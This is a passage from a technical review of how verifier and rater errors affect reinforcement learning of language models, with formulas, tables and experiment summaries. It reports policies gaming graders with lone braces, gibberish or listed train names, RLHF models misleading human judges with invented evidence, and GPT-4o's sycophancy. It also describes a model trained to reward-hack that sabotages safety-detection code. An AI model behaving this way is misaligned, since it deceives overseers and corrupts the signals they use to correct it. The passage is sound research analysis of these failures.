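| Test | Model | Rest of the problem reproduced exactly | Correct answer given |
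|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6% | 53.6% |
| MATH-500 | Llama3.1-8B | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| LiveMathBench, released in 2025 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0% | 2.0% |
| LiveMathBench, released in 2025 | Llama3.1-8B | 0% | 1.0% |

Qwen had very likely seen the problems, since it could reproduce more than half of the missing text word for word.

The researchers combined this with the clipping explanation. If the model has memorised an answer, the tokens in that answer already have high probability, and clipping favours likely tokens. In their example, a token with probability 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which it can't reach because probabilities can't exceed 1. A token at 0.5, a typical value in unfamiliar arithmetic, stays between 0.4 and 0.6 and gets almost no net push. Random rewards could then bring out memorised answers without teaching anything new. The researchers assume that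 the model first learns the answer format, but they don't explain how random rewards would teach it.

To test on problems no model could have memorised, they generated arithmetic expressions of five or ten steps. They trained on 700 problems of each length and tested on 300 others. Exact answers were too rare for a reward based only on them, so the "correct" reward gave partial credit for close answers. With it, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and reversed rewards caused a rapid collapse.

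This shows that random rewards do not improve mathematical ability in general, but it does not show that memorisation caused the gains on MATH-500. The sums also removed the benefit of writing code without running it, an otherwise useful habit that works poorly for calculating long decimals. Shao and colleagues report that the model stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which word-for-word recall would not explain.

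Their results on the AIME competition do fit memorisation. On the 2024 problems, random, format and wrong-label rewards each raised the score by about 10 points, compared with 15.3 for rewards based on correct answers. On the 2025 problems, which were written after the model's training data cutoff, the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. However, each year has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points.

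Chen and colleagues argue that the improvement doesn't require contamination, because they chose training problems that don't appear in Qwen's listed sources and because a Llama model improved as well. But clean training problems don't rule out contamination if the model has memorised the test. Chen and colleagues are also inconsistent about Llama. They write in one place that contamination affects the base model and the model it learned from, and elsewhere that nobody has reported any.

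### Rewards from the model's own confidence

Some training methods derive the reward from the model itself, for example by rewarding the most common answer in a group of its outputs, or outputs to which it gives high probability. These rewards depend on the output, so the expected gradient is not zero, but they contain no information from outside the model.

In the 17 × 6 example, the model answers 92 half the time and 102, the correct answer, a fifth of the time. A majority vote over many rollouts would therefore reward 92, just as an answer key that wrongly listed 92 would. Repeating the vote at each step doesn't correct this, because the earlier rewards have already made 92 more common.

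He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, call this sharpening. Suppose a KL penalty with weight $\beta$ ties each round of training to the policy from the round before. If $p$ is the probability of the majority answer, the best policy for that round has probability $p^*$, where

$$\frac{p^*}{1 - p^*} = e^{1/\beta} \, \frac{p}{1 - p}$$

With $\beta = 1$, an answer that starts with a probability of 50% would rise to 73%, 88% and then 95% over three rounds. A real update moves the probability only part of the way towards each new value. He et al. prove that it still approaches 100%, provided that the majority answer never changes and every update makes that answer more likely. This raises accuracy if the majority answer is right and lowers it if the answer is wrong.

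In one experiment, Qwen3-1.7B-Base was trained separately on each of 25 MATH-500 problems for 100 passes, with a reward for being certain. On 22 of the problems, training only made the model more confident, without changing whether its top answer was right. The top answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one.

On a larger set of about 17,000 problems, majority-vote training at first improved performance, matching or beating training with true answers on three competition tests. With more steps, the model agreed with itself more and more, while its accuracy and the share of correct rewards declined. He and colleagues tried five such rewards and varied the batch size, sampling temperature, KL penalty and number of rollouts. Performance eventually declined under nearly every combination, and even under the most stable ones it did so after roughly 1,000 steps.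 The form of the collapse depended on the reward. When they rewarded the probability of the whole output, the model gave very short answers, since every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low entropy often led the model to pad its answers with repeated words, which are easy to predict.

Shao and colleagues' majority-vote run showed no such collapse, but it lasted only 300 steps. Its labels also came from the untrained model and stayed fixed, so the policy could not change them as it learned.

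With 32 or 128 training problems, performance stayed stable for all 600 steps, but with 512 or more, the model's answers increasingly converged on wrong ones. The contrast between 32 and 512 problems held across three random seeds. He et al. suggest that a model trained on a small set settles on answers to those problems without changing much about how it behaves elsewhere.

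## What happens when real graders err in consistent ways?

Real graders repeat their mistakes. A program that can't parse a right answer will reject it every time, and many human raters favor confident, agreeable replies. People disagree about how much harm such errors do, most sharply over human ratings, which developers use to train chatbots on tasks that no program can check.

### Three expectations about biased ratings

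An optimist might expect slightly biased ratings to make a model only slightly worse, since image classifiers learned handwritten digits well with twenty noisy labels for every correct one. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a dialogue on AI risk, begins with a similar question. If a reward model is wrong in some places, we lose something of value in those places, but why would that be catastrophic?

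The dialogue is about item 20 of Yudkowsky's *List of Lethalities*, a list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. Yudkowsky writes there that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so a system that learns to predict ratings well will learn the errors too. Maximising the predicted rating then favours the cases where raters are most mistaken, and Yudkowsky argues that maximising it perfectly would kill the raters.

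In the digit experiments, the right label was always at least as common as any wrong one, so they don't refute him. If most raters believe a falsehood, the wrong label is the most common one.

Others point out that policy-gradient training acts only on what the policy samples. A chatbot may be able to describe how to bribe a rater, but training can't reinforce bribery unless the chatbot tries it and gets a good rating. On this view, a model that starts out imitating human text and mostly gets sensible rewards will mostly behave sensibly.

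One reply is that citations nobody checks are a better example than bribes, because they work on raters and turn up in ordinary samples. A bribe doesn't work on a rater who knows the chatbot has no money. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* describes this as adverse selection, in which raters penalise the misrepresentations they catch and reward the ones they miss, so training gradually favours the kind they can't catch. A KL penalty offers limited protection because it mainly discourages outputs that the reference model would almost never write, and flattery and false claims are common in web text.

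The two speakers also disagree about what kind of error matters. One says an approximate reward is safe if it is roughly right everywhere, and that the danger comes from situations where it is wildly wrong. He allows an exception for outputs that both the true and the approximate reward score very low, much as Shang and colleagues found for errors on low-scoring outputs. The other answers that small mismatches can matter too, giving the example that when he tried to read more pages per day, he switched to easier books.

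They also disagree about what a model learns from mostly correct ratings. One expects the model to learn a mixture of doing what is good and doing what looks good, which should discourage extreme plans such as seizing control of the rating process. The other expects heavy training on ratings to produce a system that aims at the rating process itself.

Data from existing graders can show how large consistent errors are, whether training makes them more frequent, and whether their effects spread, though nobody has data on an AI that maximises ratings perfectly.

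### Checkers that reject right answers

Rule-based checkers, which compare a model's answer with a reference answer, make many consistent mistakes. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, generated four answers to each of more than 250,000 mathematics problems and examined about 226,000 answers that a widely used checker had marked wrong. Two language models agreed that 38.5% of these answers were right. The researchers reviewed 200 of them by hand and disagreed with the models on only one.

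The 38.5% is the share of rejected answers that were right, not the false-negative rate. If nearly all the answers the checker passed were right, it rejected only about 10% of right answers.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found a similar rate in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, where they tested three rule-based checkers on answers from a strong reasoning model, with GPT-4o as the reference judge. The checkers rejected 14% of correct answers on average and up to 22% on the hardest dataset, but over 99% of the answers they accepted were correct. They rejected a larger share of correct answers from stronger models, partly because those models solve harder problems, whose answers are harder to check.

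*Where the Verifier Fails* tested checkers directly, without a model's answers. It rewrote reference answers in ways that kept their meaning, for example by adding a space or changing a fraction to a decimal, and collected 307,420 verdicts in total, including some on deliberately wrong answers. The four checkers differed enormously:

| Checker | Equivalent answers accepted | Main source of failures |
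|---|---|---|
| Text normaliser from DeepSeekMath | 95.2% | Spaces and punctuation |
| Text, then numerical, then symbolic comparison | 87.3% | No verdict, because the program failed |
| Math-Verify, default setting | 79.9% | Spaces and punctuation |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions only | 53.8% | Spaces and punctuation |

The last two rows are settings of the same software library, yet they disagreed on half of the answers. These percentages don't predict error rates in training, because models don't add stray line breaks as often as the audit did. That may also be why Xu and colleagues found that the main cause of errors in real answers was instead ordinary language in either the answer or the reference.

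The checker in the second row also had a consistent false positive. It allowed a relative error of one part in 10,000, so it accepted 10,001 when the right answer was 10,000. It rejected every off-by-one answer when the right answer was below 10,000, and accepted every one it gave a verdict on when the right answer was 10,000 or more. The overall acceptance rate of 16% does not show this threshold. The flaw resembles the near-miss tolerances that Egashira and colleagues planted, but it is much narrower, so a policy would have less to exploit.

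False negatives mainly remove training signal. Xu and colleagues trained two Qwen models on 5,000 hard problems and compared the checker's verdicts with those of language models. Early in training, the checker marked every sampled answer wrong for 50% of prompts, while the language models did so for only 35%. Roughly 15% of prompts therefore produced no update even though the policy had answered them correctly at least once.

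To measure how much this hurt training, the researchers added a small language model that rechecked every rejected answer. The average score on four tests rose from 51.8% to 54.5% for the general Qwen model and from 57.2% to 60.0% for the mathematics version. Most of the improvement came from a test built around answers that are hard to check. On the other three tests, the average gain was only 0.2 points for the general model and 1.6 for the mathematics version. The researchers had also chosen training problems on which the checker was known to fail, so the loss on ordinary problems is probably smaller.

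### A more accurate verifier that failed in training

Language models can recognise equivalent answers that rule-based checkers miss, but they can also accept nonsense answers. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B using a rule-based checker and a small language model that judged whatever the checker rejected. With an off-the-shelf language model, the policy's best average score on six mathematics tests was 57.3, compared with 55.0 for the rule-based checker alone.

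They then fine-tuned the second judge to verify answers. On a fixed set of answers that the rule-based checker had rejected, the judge now accepted 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%.

Training with the fine-tuned judge went worse, with the policy's best average reaching only 55.6. After about 450 iterations, the reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the same policy fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single character, such as an opening brace, or with long stretches of gibberish. On a second training dataset, using the fine-tuned judge lowered performance from 58.7 to 55.5.

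The failure did not show up on the fixed set because the answers there were models' genuine attempts to solve the problems. The set measured how well the judge handled ordinary mistakes, but a policy's mistakes may not stay ordinary during training.

Huang and colleagues then attacked several judges with fake answers to 471 problems. The table gives the share of fakes that each judge passed:

| Judge | Empty symbols | Gibberish | Misleading openings | Exploited in training? |
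|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-the-shelf, 1.5 billion parameters | 23.6% | 20.8% | 21.7% | No |
| The same model after fine-tuning | 29.5% | 10.6% | 35.0% | Yes |
| xVerify-3B | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | No |

The off-the-shelf judge was nearly as easy to fool with empty symbols as the other judge and easier to fool with gibberish, yet the policy didn't exploit it. Huang and colleagues suggest that the policy wasn't strong enough to do so. But both runs started from the same base model, so this doesn't explain why only one judge was exploited. Chance may have played a part, because a policy rarely answers with a lone brace and has to do so on a problem where the judge happens to accept it.

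The third judge, xVerify, gives a verdict without first writing out its reasoning, which leaves less text for a fake answer to influence. Throughout training with xVerify, its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's.

GPT-4o is also a language model, so this comparison could miss an error that both judges share. GPT-4o agreed closely with two human annotators on 1,000 answers, but those answers also came from before any exploitation.

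### Listing examples instead of finding a rule

Verifiers made only of fixed rules can also have flaws that training amplifies. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models puzzles that describe several eastbound and westbound trains and ask for a logical rule that separates the two groups. A good rule might be that a train goes east if it has a red car.

A simple verifier checks whether the rule gives the right direction for every train in the puzzle, so it also passes an output that just lists the eastbound trains by name. A stricter verifier renames the trains before checking, which makes the list fail but doesn't affect the red-car rule.

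The researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, one with each verifier. Under the simple verifier, both rewards rose together until about step 250. The simple reward then kept rising while the strict reward levelled off, and the final gap between them was about 3.5 on a 10-point scale. Under the strict verifier, the gap stayed near zero. This is direct evidence that the flaw in the reward caused the shortcut, though it comes from one type of puzzle and a single run with each verifier.

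Helff and colleagues also gave 1,000 puzzles to already-released models. GPT-5 nano produced a shortcut that only the simple verifier would pass on 368 of them, GPT-5 mini at its highest reasoning setting on 83, and GPT-5 on 4. GPT-4o and the other models that they believe had no RLVR training produced no such shortcuts. Some of the shortcuts were lists disguised as rules, with the names of individual cars joined by "or".

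Helff and colleagues conclude that only RLVR-trained models take these shortcuts. That is plausible, but two OLMo-3 models that had RLVR training produced none either. The researchers also had to guess how OpenAI trained its models. OLMo-3.1, which had more RLVR training than its predecessor, produced 13 shortcuts. Nearly all the shortcuts came on the harder puzzles, so some may be what a capable model writes when it can't find a rule.

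### Mistakes that work on many tasks

Faulty unit tests also reward consistent mistakes, yet the policies in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* didn't learn to exploit them. An audit of all 2,821 wrongly rewarded programs in the main experiment confirmed bugs in about 48%; many of the rest reflected quirks of the tests. The tasks that gave the most false reward could largely be predicted from the untrained model. Before training, the researcher sampled 16 programs per task from it and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the larger test set. This count had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the amount of false reward each task later gave.

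The likely difference is that the bugs had no common trigger, whereas listing the trains works on every puzzle. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) tested this idea with a very small language model and 64 multiplication problems. For each problem, the verifier accepted the right product and one wrong number. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong number while keeping the total number of errors fixed.

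Suppose the policy currently passes a fraction $V$ of the time on every problem, and the verifier accepts a particular wrong answer on a fraction $u$ of the problems. Where the verifier accepts it, the wrong answer has an advantage of $1 - V$. Where the verifier rejects it, the advantage is $-V$. If the policy gives that answer equally often on all problems, and updates carry over equally between them, the average push is

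$$u(1 - V) - (1 - u)V = u - V$$

With a pass rate of 50%, an error that works on 80% of problems gets a push of +0.3, and one that works on 10% gets a push of −0.4. If the pass rate later reaches 90%, the push on the first error falls to −0.1. A shortcut that works on every problem has $u = 1$, so its push stays positive until every answer passes.

Before training, about 13% of the model's rewarded answers were wrong, averaged over problems. After training, the share was 2.5% and true accuracy was 97% if each wrong number was rewarded on only one problem. If the same wrong number was rewarded on all of them, the share was 16% and true accuracy was 84%. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own separate parameters, it no longer mattered whether problems shared a wrong number.

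The increase from 13% to 16% is not reliable on its own, because the ten runs ended between 2% and 56%. When the learning rate was three times as high, the shared error grew in all ten runs, and at the two highest rates, even an error that worked on a single problem grew. At every learning rate where training converged, widely shared errors ended up more common than isolated ones. The formula covers only part of the update, and Li and colleagues say it can't predict exactly when an error will start to spread.

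Their explanation is a hypothesis about larger models, but it fits the evidence from those models reasonably well, because a judge that accepts a lone brace on many problems repeatedly rewards the same habit.

### What human ratings reward

Sounding confident or agreeing with the user can please people on almost any topic, so human ratings could easily reward these habits. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on human feedback makes models more correct or only more convincing. They used programming problems and questions about long passages, both of which have known right answers. People had three to ten minutes to judge whether each of the model's answers was right.

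After training, the models convinced these judges more often but did not become better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that the judges accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading questions and 18.3 on the programming problems. On the reading questions, the model learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. On the programming problems, some programs passed the tests that the judges had written but were still wrong.

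The models were small by current standards, and the judges had little time. More time or better tools would presumably have helped them. The result still supports the argument about adverse selection. The problem was detectable only because the study included correct answers to compare with the ratings.

OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. It said that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

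This account was written after the fact, without an experiment to isolate the cause. OpenAI had changed several things at once, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the user ratings contributed. The account suggests that a bias in one reward can stay hidden while other rewards counteract it, then appear when a developer changes the balance between them.

OpenAI's usual checks didn't stop the release. Its automated evaluations looked good, and users who tried the new model in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results. A trial that measures whether users like the answers misses the same errors as a reward based on user approval.

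*Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves that when a verifier passes all right answers and some wrong ones, a monitor can't detect the errors from the training prompts, outputs, rewards and gradients alone, however much data it has. That record would be the same whichever of the passing answers were wrong.

A rising reward doesn't show that the model is giving more right answers. If the pass rate climbs from 50% to 70% while the wrong share of passing answers grows from 20% to 50%, the share of right answers falls from 40% to 35%. The proof assumes that the monitor has no information about correctness beyond the verifier's output, but a person can also read the answers and tell that something is wrong when a lone brace appears where a number should be.

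### Does a rewarded flaw change other behaviour?

Rewarding a flaw in one task can change behaviour in tasks where that flaw never earned a reward. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a language model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as ending a program early with a code that signals success. They then trained it on programming tasks from Anthropic's production training that they knew were vulnerable to these tricks.

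After the model learned to cheat, it also did worse on all the researchers' tests of misaligned behaviour. It reasoned about harmful goals and cooperated with fictional attackers. When the researchers asked it to work on code for a safety project, including a tool for detecting this sort of cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts. The programming tasks had not rewarded any of these behaviours.

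How far misbehaviour spread beyond cheating depended on how the training prompt described the cheating. When the prompt said that cheating was acceptable in this setting, the model still cheated almost all the time, but other misaligned behaviour fell by 75% to 90%. The grader rewarded the same tricks in both cases, so the reward errors alone can't account for the difference. A likely explanation is that the model had already learned from human text to associate forbidden cheating with other bad conduct, and the permissive prompt weakened that association.

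*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* points out that its wrongly rewarded programs looked like honest attempts, not cheating. The Anthropic experiment therefore doesn't show that rewarding an ordinary bug would make a model sabotage safety research. The experiment used real tasks, but it also gave the model a head start by teaching it the tricks.

### How the three expectations hold up

The expectation of small losses is reliable when a grader mostly rejects right answers or when each wrong answer earns a reward on only a few tasks, but unreliable when one easy habit earns a reward almost everywhere. The clearest counterexample is Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned judge, which made fewer mistakes than its predecessor on a fixed set and still ruined the training run. The digit experiments are a poor guide to such cases because a policy can change which answers the judge will grade next, and a classifier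 has no such influence over its images.

Yudkowsky's claim that systems will learn their graders' regular errors has considerable support. The policies found the brace and the list of trains within a few hundred steps, and human feedback made wrong answers harder for people to spot. But policies don't learn to exploit every regular error. They exploited neither the off-the-shelf judge's flaws nor the faulty unit tests. The experiments neither confirm nor refute his further claim that perfectly maximising human ratings would be lethal, because it concerns a far more capable system than any they tested.

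The view that reward only weights sampled behaviour explains why policies did not exploit some of these flaws, but it gives less assurance that they never will. Longer training gives a policy more chances to find an exploit, as may have happened between OLMo-3 and OLMo-3.1. An output can also become more likely without being sampled and rewarded. The Anthropic model learned to sabotage code without ever being rewarded for sabotage, because training on other outputs had changed the parameters that all its behaviour shares.

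## Can reward errors be corrected during training?

If a trainer knows how often a verifier makes random errors, a simple formula can make the rewards right on average. The formula comes from research on noisy labels, and two groups applied it to RLVR in 2025. It helps less than it seems to, because policy-gradient training already removes most of what the formula corrects. The formula also can't remove systematic errors.

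### Making noisy rewards right on average

Suppose again that a verifier fails right answers at rate $\delta_N$ and passes wrong ones at rate $\delta_P$. The trainer wants to replace the observed rewards of 1 and 0 with two new numbers, $a$ for a pass and $b$ for a fail, so that right answers earn 1 on average and wrong answers earn 0:

$$(1 - \delta_N)\,a + \delta_N\,b = 1, \qquad \delta_P\,a + (1 - \delta_P)\,b = 0$$

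Subtracting the second equation from the first gives $J(a - b) = 1$. Putting this back into the second gives $b = -\delta_P / J$ and $a = (1 - \delta_P)/J$. A single formula covers both cases:

$$\hat r = \frac{r - \delta_P}{J}$$

This is the backward correction. For the earlier verifier with 20% false negatives and 30% false positives, $J$ is 0.5, so a pass becomes 1.4 and a fail becomes −0.6. A right answer then earns $0.8 \times 1.4 - 0.2 \times 0.6 = 1$ on average, and a wrong one earns $0.3 \times 1.4 - 0.7 \times 0.6 = 0$. Individual rewards are still wrong as often as before, and they now vary twice as much.

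*Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan and colleagues, 2013) used this argument to correct a classifier's loss when some training labels had flipped at random. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2020) did the same for rewards in control tasks. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) and *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026) brought the correction to language models. Both papers first appeared in October 2025.

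### A correction that needs only the false-negative rate

The false-positive rate is often hard to estimate, so Cai and colleagues also propose a forward correction that doesn't use it. This correction multiplies each answer's log-probability gradient by $\delta_N$ if the answer passes and by $\delta_N - 1$ if it fails.

With 20% false negatives, these weights are +0.2 and −0.8. A right answer gets an average weight of $0.8 \times 0.2 - 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0$. If the false-positive rate is 30%, a wrong answer gets $0.3 \times 0.2 - 0.7 \times 0.8 = -0.5$, which is $-J$. On average, the update therefore only pushes down the probability of wrong answers, and right answers become more likely because the probabilities must add to 1. In the 17 × 6 example, the logit of 102 rises by 0.08.

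It also rises by 0.08 with no correction. The forward weight is $r - (1 - \delta_N)$, the observed reward minus a constant. Subtracting a constant doesn't change the average update, so even a badly wrong estimate of the false-negative rate would leave the average the same. Cai and colleagues acknowledge this but note that the constant can still matter with clipping and small batches.

In their own test, they trained a model with a true false-negative rate of 0.2. Varying the forward correction's estimate of that rate between 0.1 and 0.3 made little difference. The backward correction did worse when they overestimated the error rates, because overestimates make the divisor $J$ too small and the corrected rewards too large.

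### Why GRPO cancels both corrections

Both corrections turn each reward $r$ into $ar + b$, with the same positive $a$ and the same $b$ for every rollout. GRPO then subtracts the group mean, which removes $b$, and divides by the group's standard deviation, which removes $a$:

$$\frac{(a r_i + b) - (a \bar r + b)}{a \operatorname{std}(r)} = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

For a group of eight answers in which two pass, the verifier above gives:

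| Rewards | Pass | Fail | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if passed | Advantage if failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Backward correction | 1.4 | −0.6 | −0.10 | 0.87 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Forward correction | 0.2 | −0.8 | −0.55 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |

Both papers avoid the problem by changing how they compute advantages. For the backward correction, Cai and colleagues subtract the average corrected reward of the other rollouts and divide by a fixed or slowly changing number instead of the group's standard deviation. For the forward correction, they use the weights directly, without subtracting a baseline or dividing by the standard deviation. If every answer in a group fails, the forward correction makes all of them less likely, whereas GRPO would give them zero advantage.

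El Mansouri and colleagues mostly use Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by the standard deviation, so the corrected advantage is the ordinary advantage multiplied by $1/J$.

For GRPO itself, the correction divides by an estimate of the standard deviation that a perfect verifier's rewards would have had. This estimate comes from the variance of the corrected rewards, minus the variance that verifier noise should add. It is unreliable with the paper's groups of five. At a false positive rate of 20% and a false negative rate of 10%, when only one answer in a group passes, its advantage is +4.0 instead of GRPO's usual +2.0, even though a lone pass is especially likely to be a false positive. At rates of 30% and 20%, the estimated variance for such a group is −0.08, so the program has to substitute a small positive number.

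El Mansouri and colleagues also tested the plain backward correction with GRPO. It scored 3.65 points below uncorrected training with one reward model and 0.76 points above it with another. By their own argument, the plain correction should not change GRPO's updates, so the drop must come from chance or from some detail of the implementation. They instead read it as confirmation that the correction needs the variance adjustment. In the same experiment, the full correction improved on uncorrected training by 2.65 and 2.81 points, both less than the unexplained drop.

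### What the corrected runs gained

El Mansouri and colleagues first planted random errors while training two small models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They used Dr. GRPO and made ten passes through the data. The final accuracies were:

| False positives | False negatives | J | Qwen3-0.6B, uncorrected | Qwen3-0.6B, corrected | Llama-3.2-1B, uncorrected | Llama-3.2-1B, corrected |
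|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 74.3% | – | 65.7% | – |
| 5% | 15% | 0.8 | 71.1% | 71.8% | 60.1% | 70.6% |
| 10% | 20% | 0.7 | 69.4% | 71.2% | 59.8% | 71.0% |
| 20% | 30% | 0.5 | 65.9% | 70.6% | 53.0% | 68.5% |
| 30% | 40% | 0.3 | 62.2% | 68.3% | 50.2% | 54.7% |
| 40% | 50% | 0.1 | 48.4% | 56.3% | 35.0% | 38.5% |

The correction helped in all ten comparisons, and in six more with larger models on a harder mathematics test, which is hard to explain by chance alone. Three of the corrected Llama runs even beat training with a perfect verifier. The formula can at most make rewards correct on average, so removing bias can't explain this extra improvement. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularisation, helping the model generalise. The extra improvement could also be due to chance, since they used one fixed random seed.

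They then replaced the planted errors with errors from real reward models, whose scores they converted to pass or fail. To estimate the error rates, they set aside 20% of the training data and corrupted half of the correct answers by changing numbers or adding bugs. Llama's accuracy on GSM8K rose 6.7 points, from 52.5% to 59.2%, with a reward model that rejected 39% of correct answers and accepted 2% of wrong ones. This was the largest gain the paper reports with a real reward model. The other three combinations of model and reward model gained 2.3 to 4.5 points under Dr. GRPO. On programming problems, where the reward model accepted 53% of wrong answers, the gains were 1.5 and 0.1 points.

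A reward model gives the same answer the same score every time, so its errors aren't random noise. Its false-positive rate on deliberately spoiled answers may also differ from its rate on the policy's own mistakes. The correction may still have helped even though its assumptions didn't hold.

Cai and colleagues estimated the false-negative rate during training instead. Their main verifier was a rule-based checker, and a small language model rechecked a random 10% of the answers it rejected. Suppose the checker accepts 400 of 1,024 answers, and the language model rechecks 62 of the 624 rejected answers and accepts 14. Because only a tenth were rechecked, multiplying by ten gives about 140 false negatives. If all 400 accepted answers are correct, the false-negative rate is $140 / (140 + 400)$, or 26%. A running average smooths this estimate from step to step.

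They trained four models on mathematics and tested them on six benchmarks. These are the average scores on a single attempt:

| Model | Untrained | Checker only | With rechecks | With rechecks and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

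The correction beat the checker alone by 1.4 to 2.4 points. With eight attempts per problem, it did better with two of the models and slightly worse with the other two.

The gains were much larger when Cai and colleagues deliberately added errors, partly because uncorrected training did so badly. In one experiment, the verifier passed 20% of wrong answers and failed 5% or 45% of right ones, depending on their format. Uncorrected training lowered the average score from 20.3 to 17.6, while the corrections raised it to 31.2 and 31.9. Yet $J$ was 0.75 for one kind of format and 0.35 for the other, so the uncorrected model should have improved, as Rad and colleagues' programming model did with a $J$ of 0.3. In another experiment, with 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, uncorrected training lowered Llama's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 60.7 to 50.0. Slower learning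 wouldn't lower scores, so something else made these runs unstable, and the corrected versions avoided it.

### Is it just a change in learning rate?

Egashira and colleagues describe Cai and colleagues' correction as effectively a change in learning rate. This is right for the average update in plain REINFORCE, which the backward correction multiplies by $1/J$ and the forward correction leaves unchanged.

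Both groups used AdamW, a version of Adam, which rescales gradients and so largely undoes a constant multiplier. It doesn't undo a change in the balance between the reward and the KL penalty. Multiplying the rewards by $1/J$ shifts this balance as much as multiplying the penalty weight by $J$. In El Mansouri and colleagues' Dr. GRPO runs with $J = 0.5$, the correction therefore amounts to cutting the penalty weight from 0.01 to 0.005, with some further effect on step size.

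Cai and colleagues' comparison also changes more than the learning rate, because their uncorrected runs divide by the group's standard deviation and their corrected runs don't. Neither paper compares its correction with making these changes by hand, so it is unclear whether knowing the error rates helped. It could help if the rates differed between prompts, because the correction would then give more weight to prompts where the verifier is less informative. El Mansouri and colleagues' theory allows the rates to differ, but their experiments use the same two rates for every prompt.

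Noisy-label research also helps show why so little is left to correct. A loss is symmetric if its values for all the possible labels always add up to the same total. If wrong labels are spread evenly over the other classes, they only shrink a symmetric loss and add a constant to it, so the best prediction stays the same. In classification, policy gradient minimises one minus the label's probability, which is a symmetric loss, unlike cross-entropy. This helps explain why policy-gradient training settled on the majority answer when 40% of labels were wrong.

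Peer loss subtracts the loss on a randomly mismatched example and label from the loss on each example. For two classes, this removes the constant that noise adds and leaves the clean loss multiplied by $J$, without requiring knowledge of the error rates. Subtracting a baseline from the reward has the same effect.

### Does noise lower the final accuracy?

El Mansouri and colleagues prove that noise leads to a strictly worse final policy, while Rad and colleagues concluded that it only slows learning. Both can be true, because El Mansouri and colleagues assume a KL penalty with a fixed weight $\beta$ and Rad and colleagues assume none. The earlier formula for training with this penalty used raw rewards. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, so it settles where

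$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{1-p_{\text{ref}}} \; e^{J / (\beta \tilde\sigma)}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of a right answer, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability for the reference model, and $\tilde\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. Noise lowers $J/\tilde\sigma$, so $p$ settles at a lower value.

At the penalty weight used in the experiments, this difference is negligible. The standard deviation is at most 0.5, so with $\beta = 0.01$ and $J = 0.1$ the exponential is at least $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. A model that started at 20% accuracy would end up wrong less than once in 100 million answers. The proof therefore can't explain why Qwen reached only 48.4% at that noise level. The shortfall is probably due to training stopping long before the policy settled, and to noise in individual updates. That fits the view that noise mainly slows learning,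 though it doesn't show that the noisy runs would have caught up.

### Why no formula removes systematic errors

The corrections assume that every wrong answer is equally likely to pass the verifier. If the verifier that passed every answer containing "python" passes 5% of wrong answers overall and never fails a right one, the backward correction turns a pass into $(1 - 0.05)/0.95 = 1$ and a fail into about −0.05. A wrong answer containing "python" still earns the same reward as a right answer.

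Cai and colleagues show that when errors depend on more than correctness, the update keeps a bias equal to

$$\operatorname{Cov}(w, G \mid r^*)$$

where $w$ is the correction's weight, $G$ is the gradient of the answer's log-probability and $r^*$ is the oracle reward. The bias is zero if passes and fails fall at random among equally correct answers. If passes favour some feature of the answer, such as the word "python", the update still reinforces that feature.

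Using a separate error rate for each kind of answer wouldn't solve this. The verifier passes right and wrong answers alike when they contain "python", so its verdicts give no information about which of these answers are right. For this group, $J$ is 0 and the formula divides by zero.

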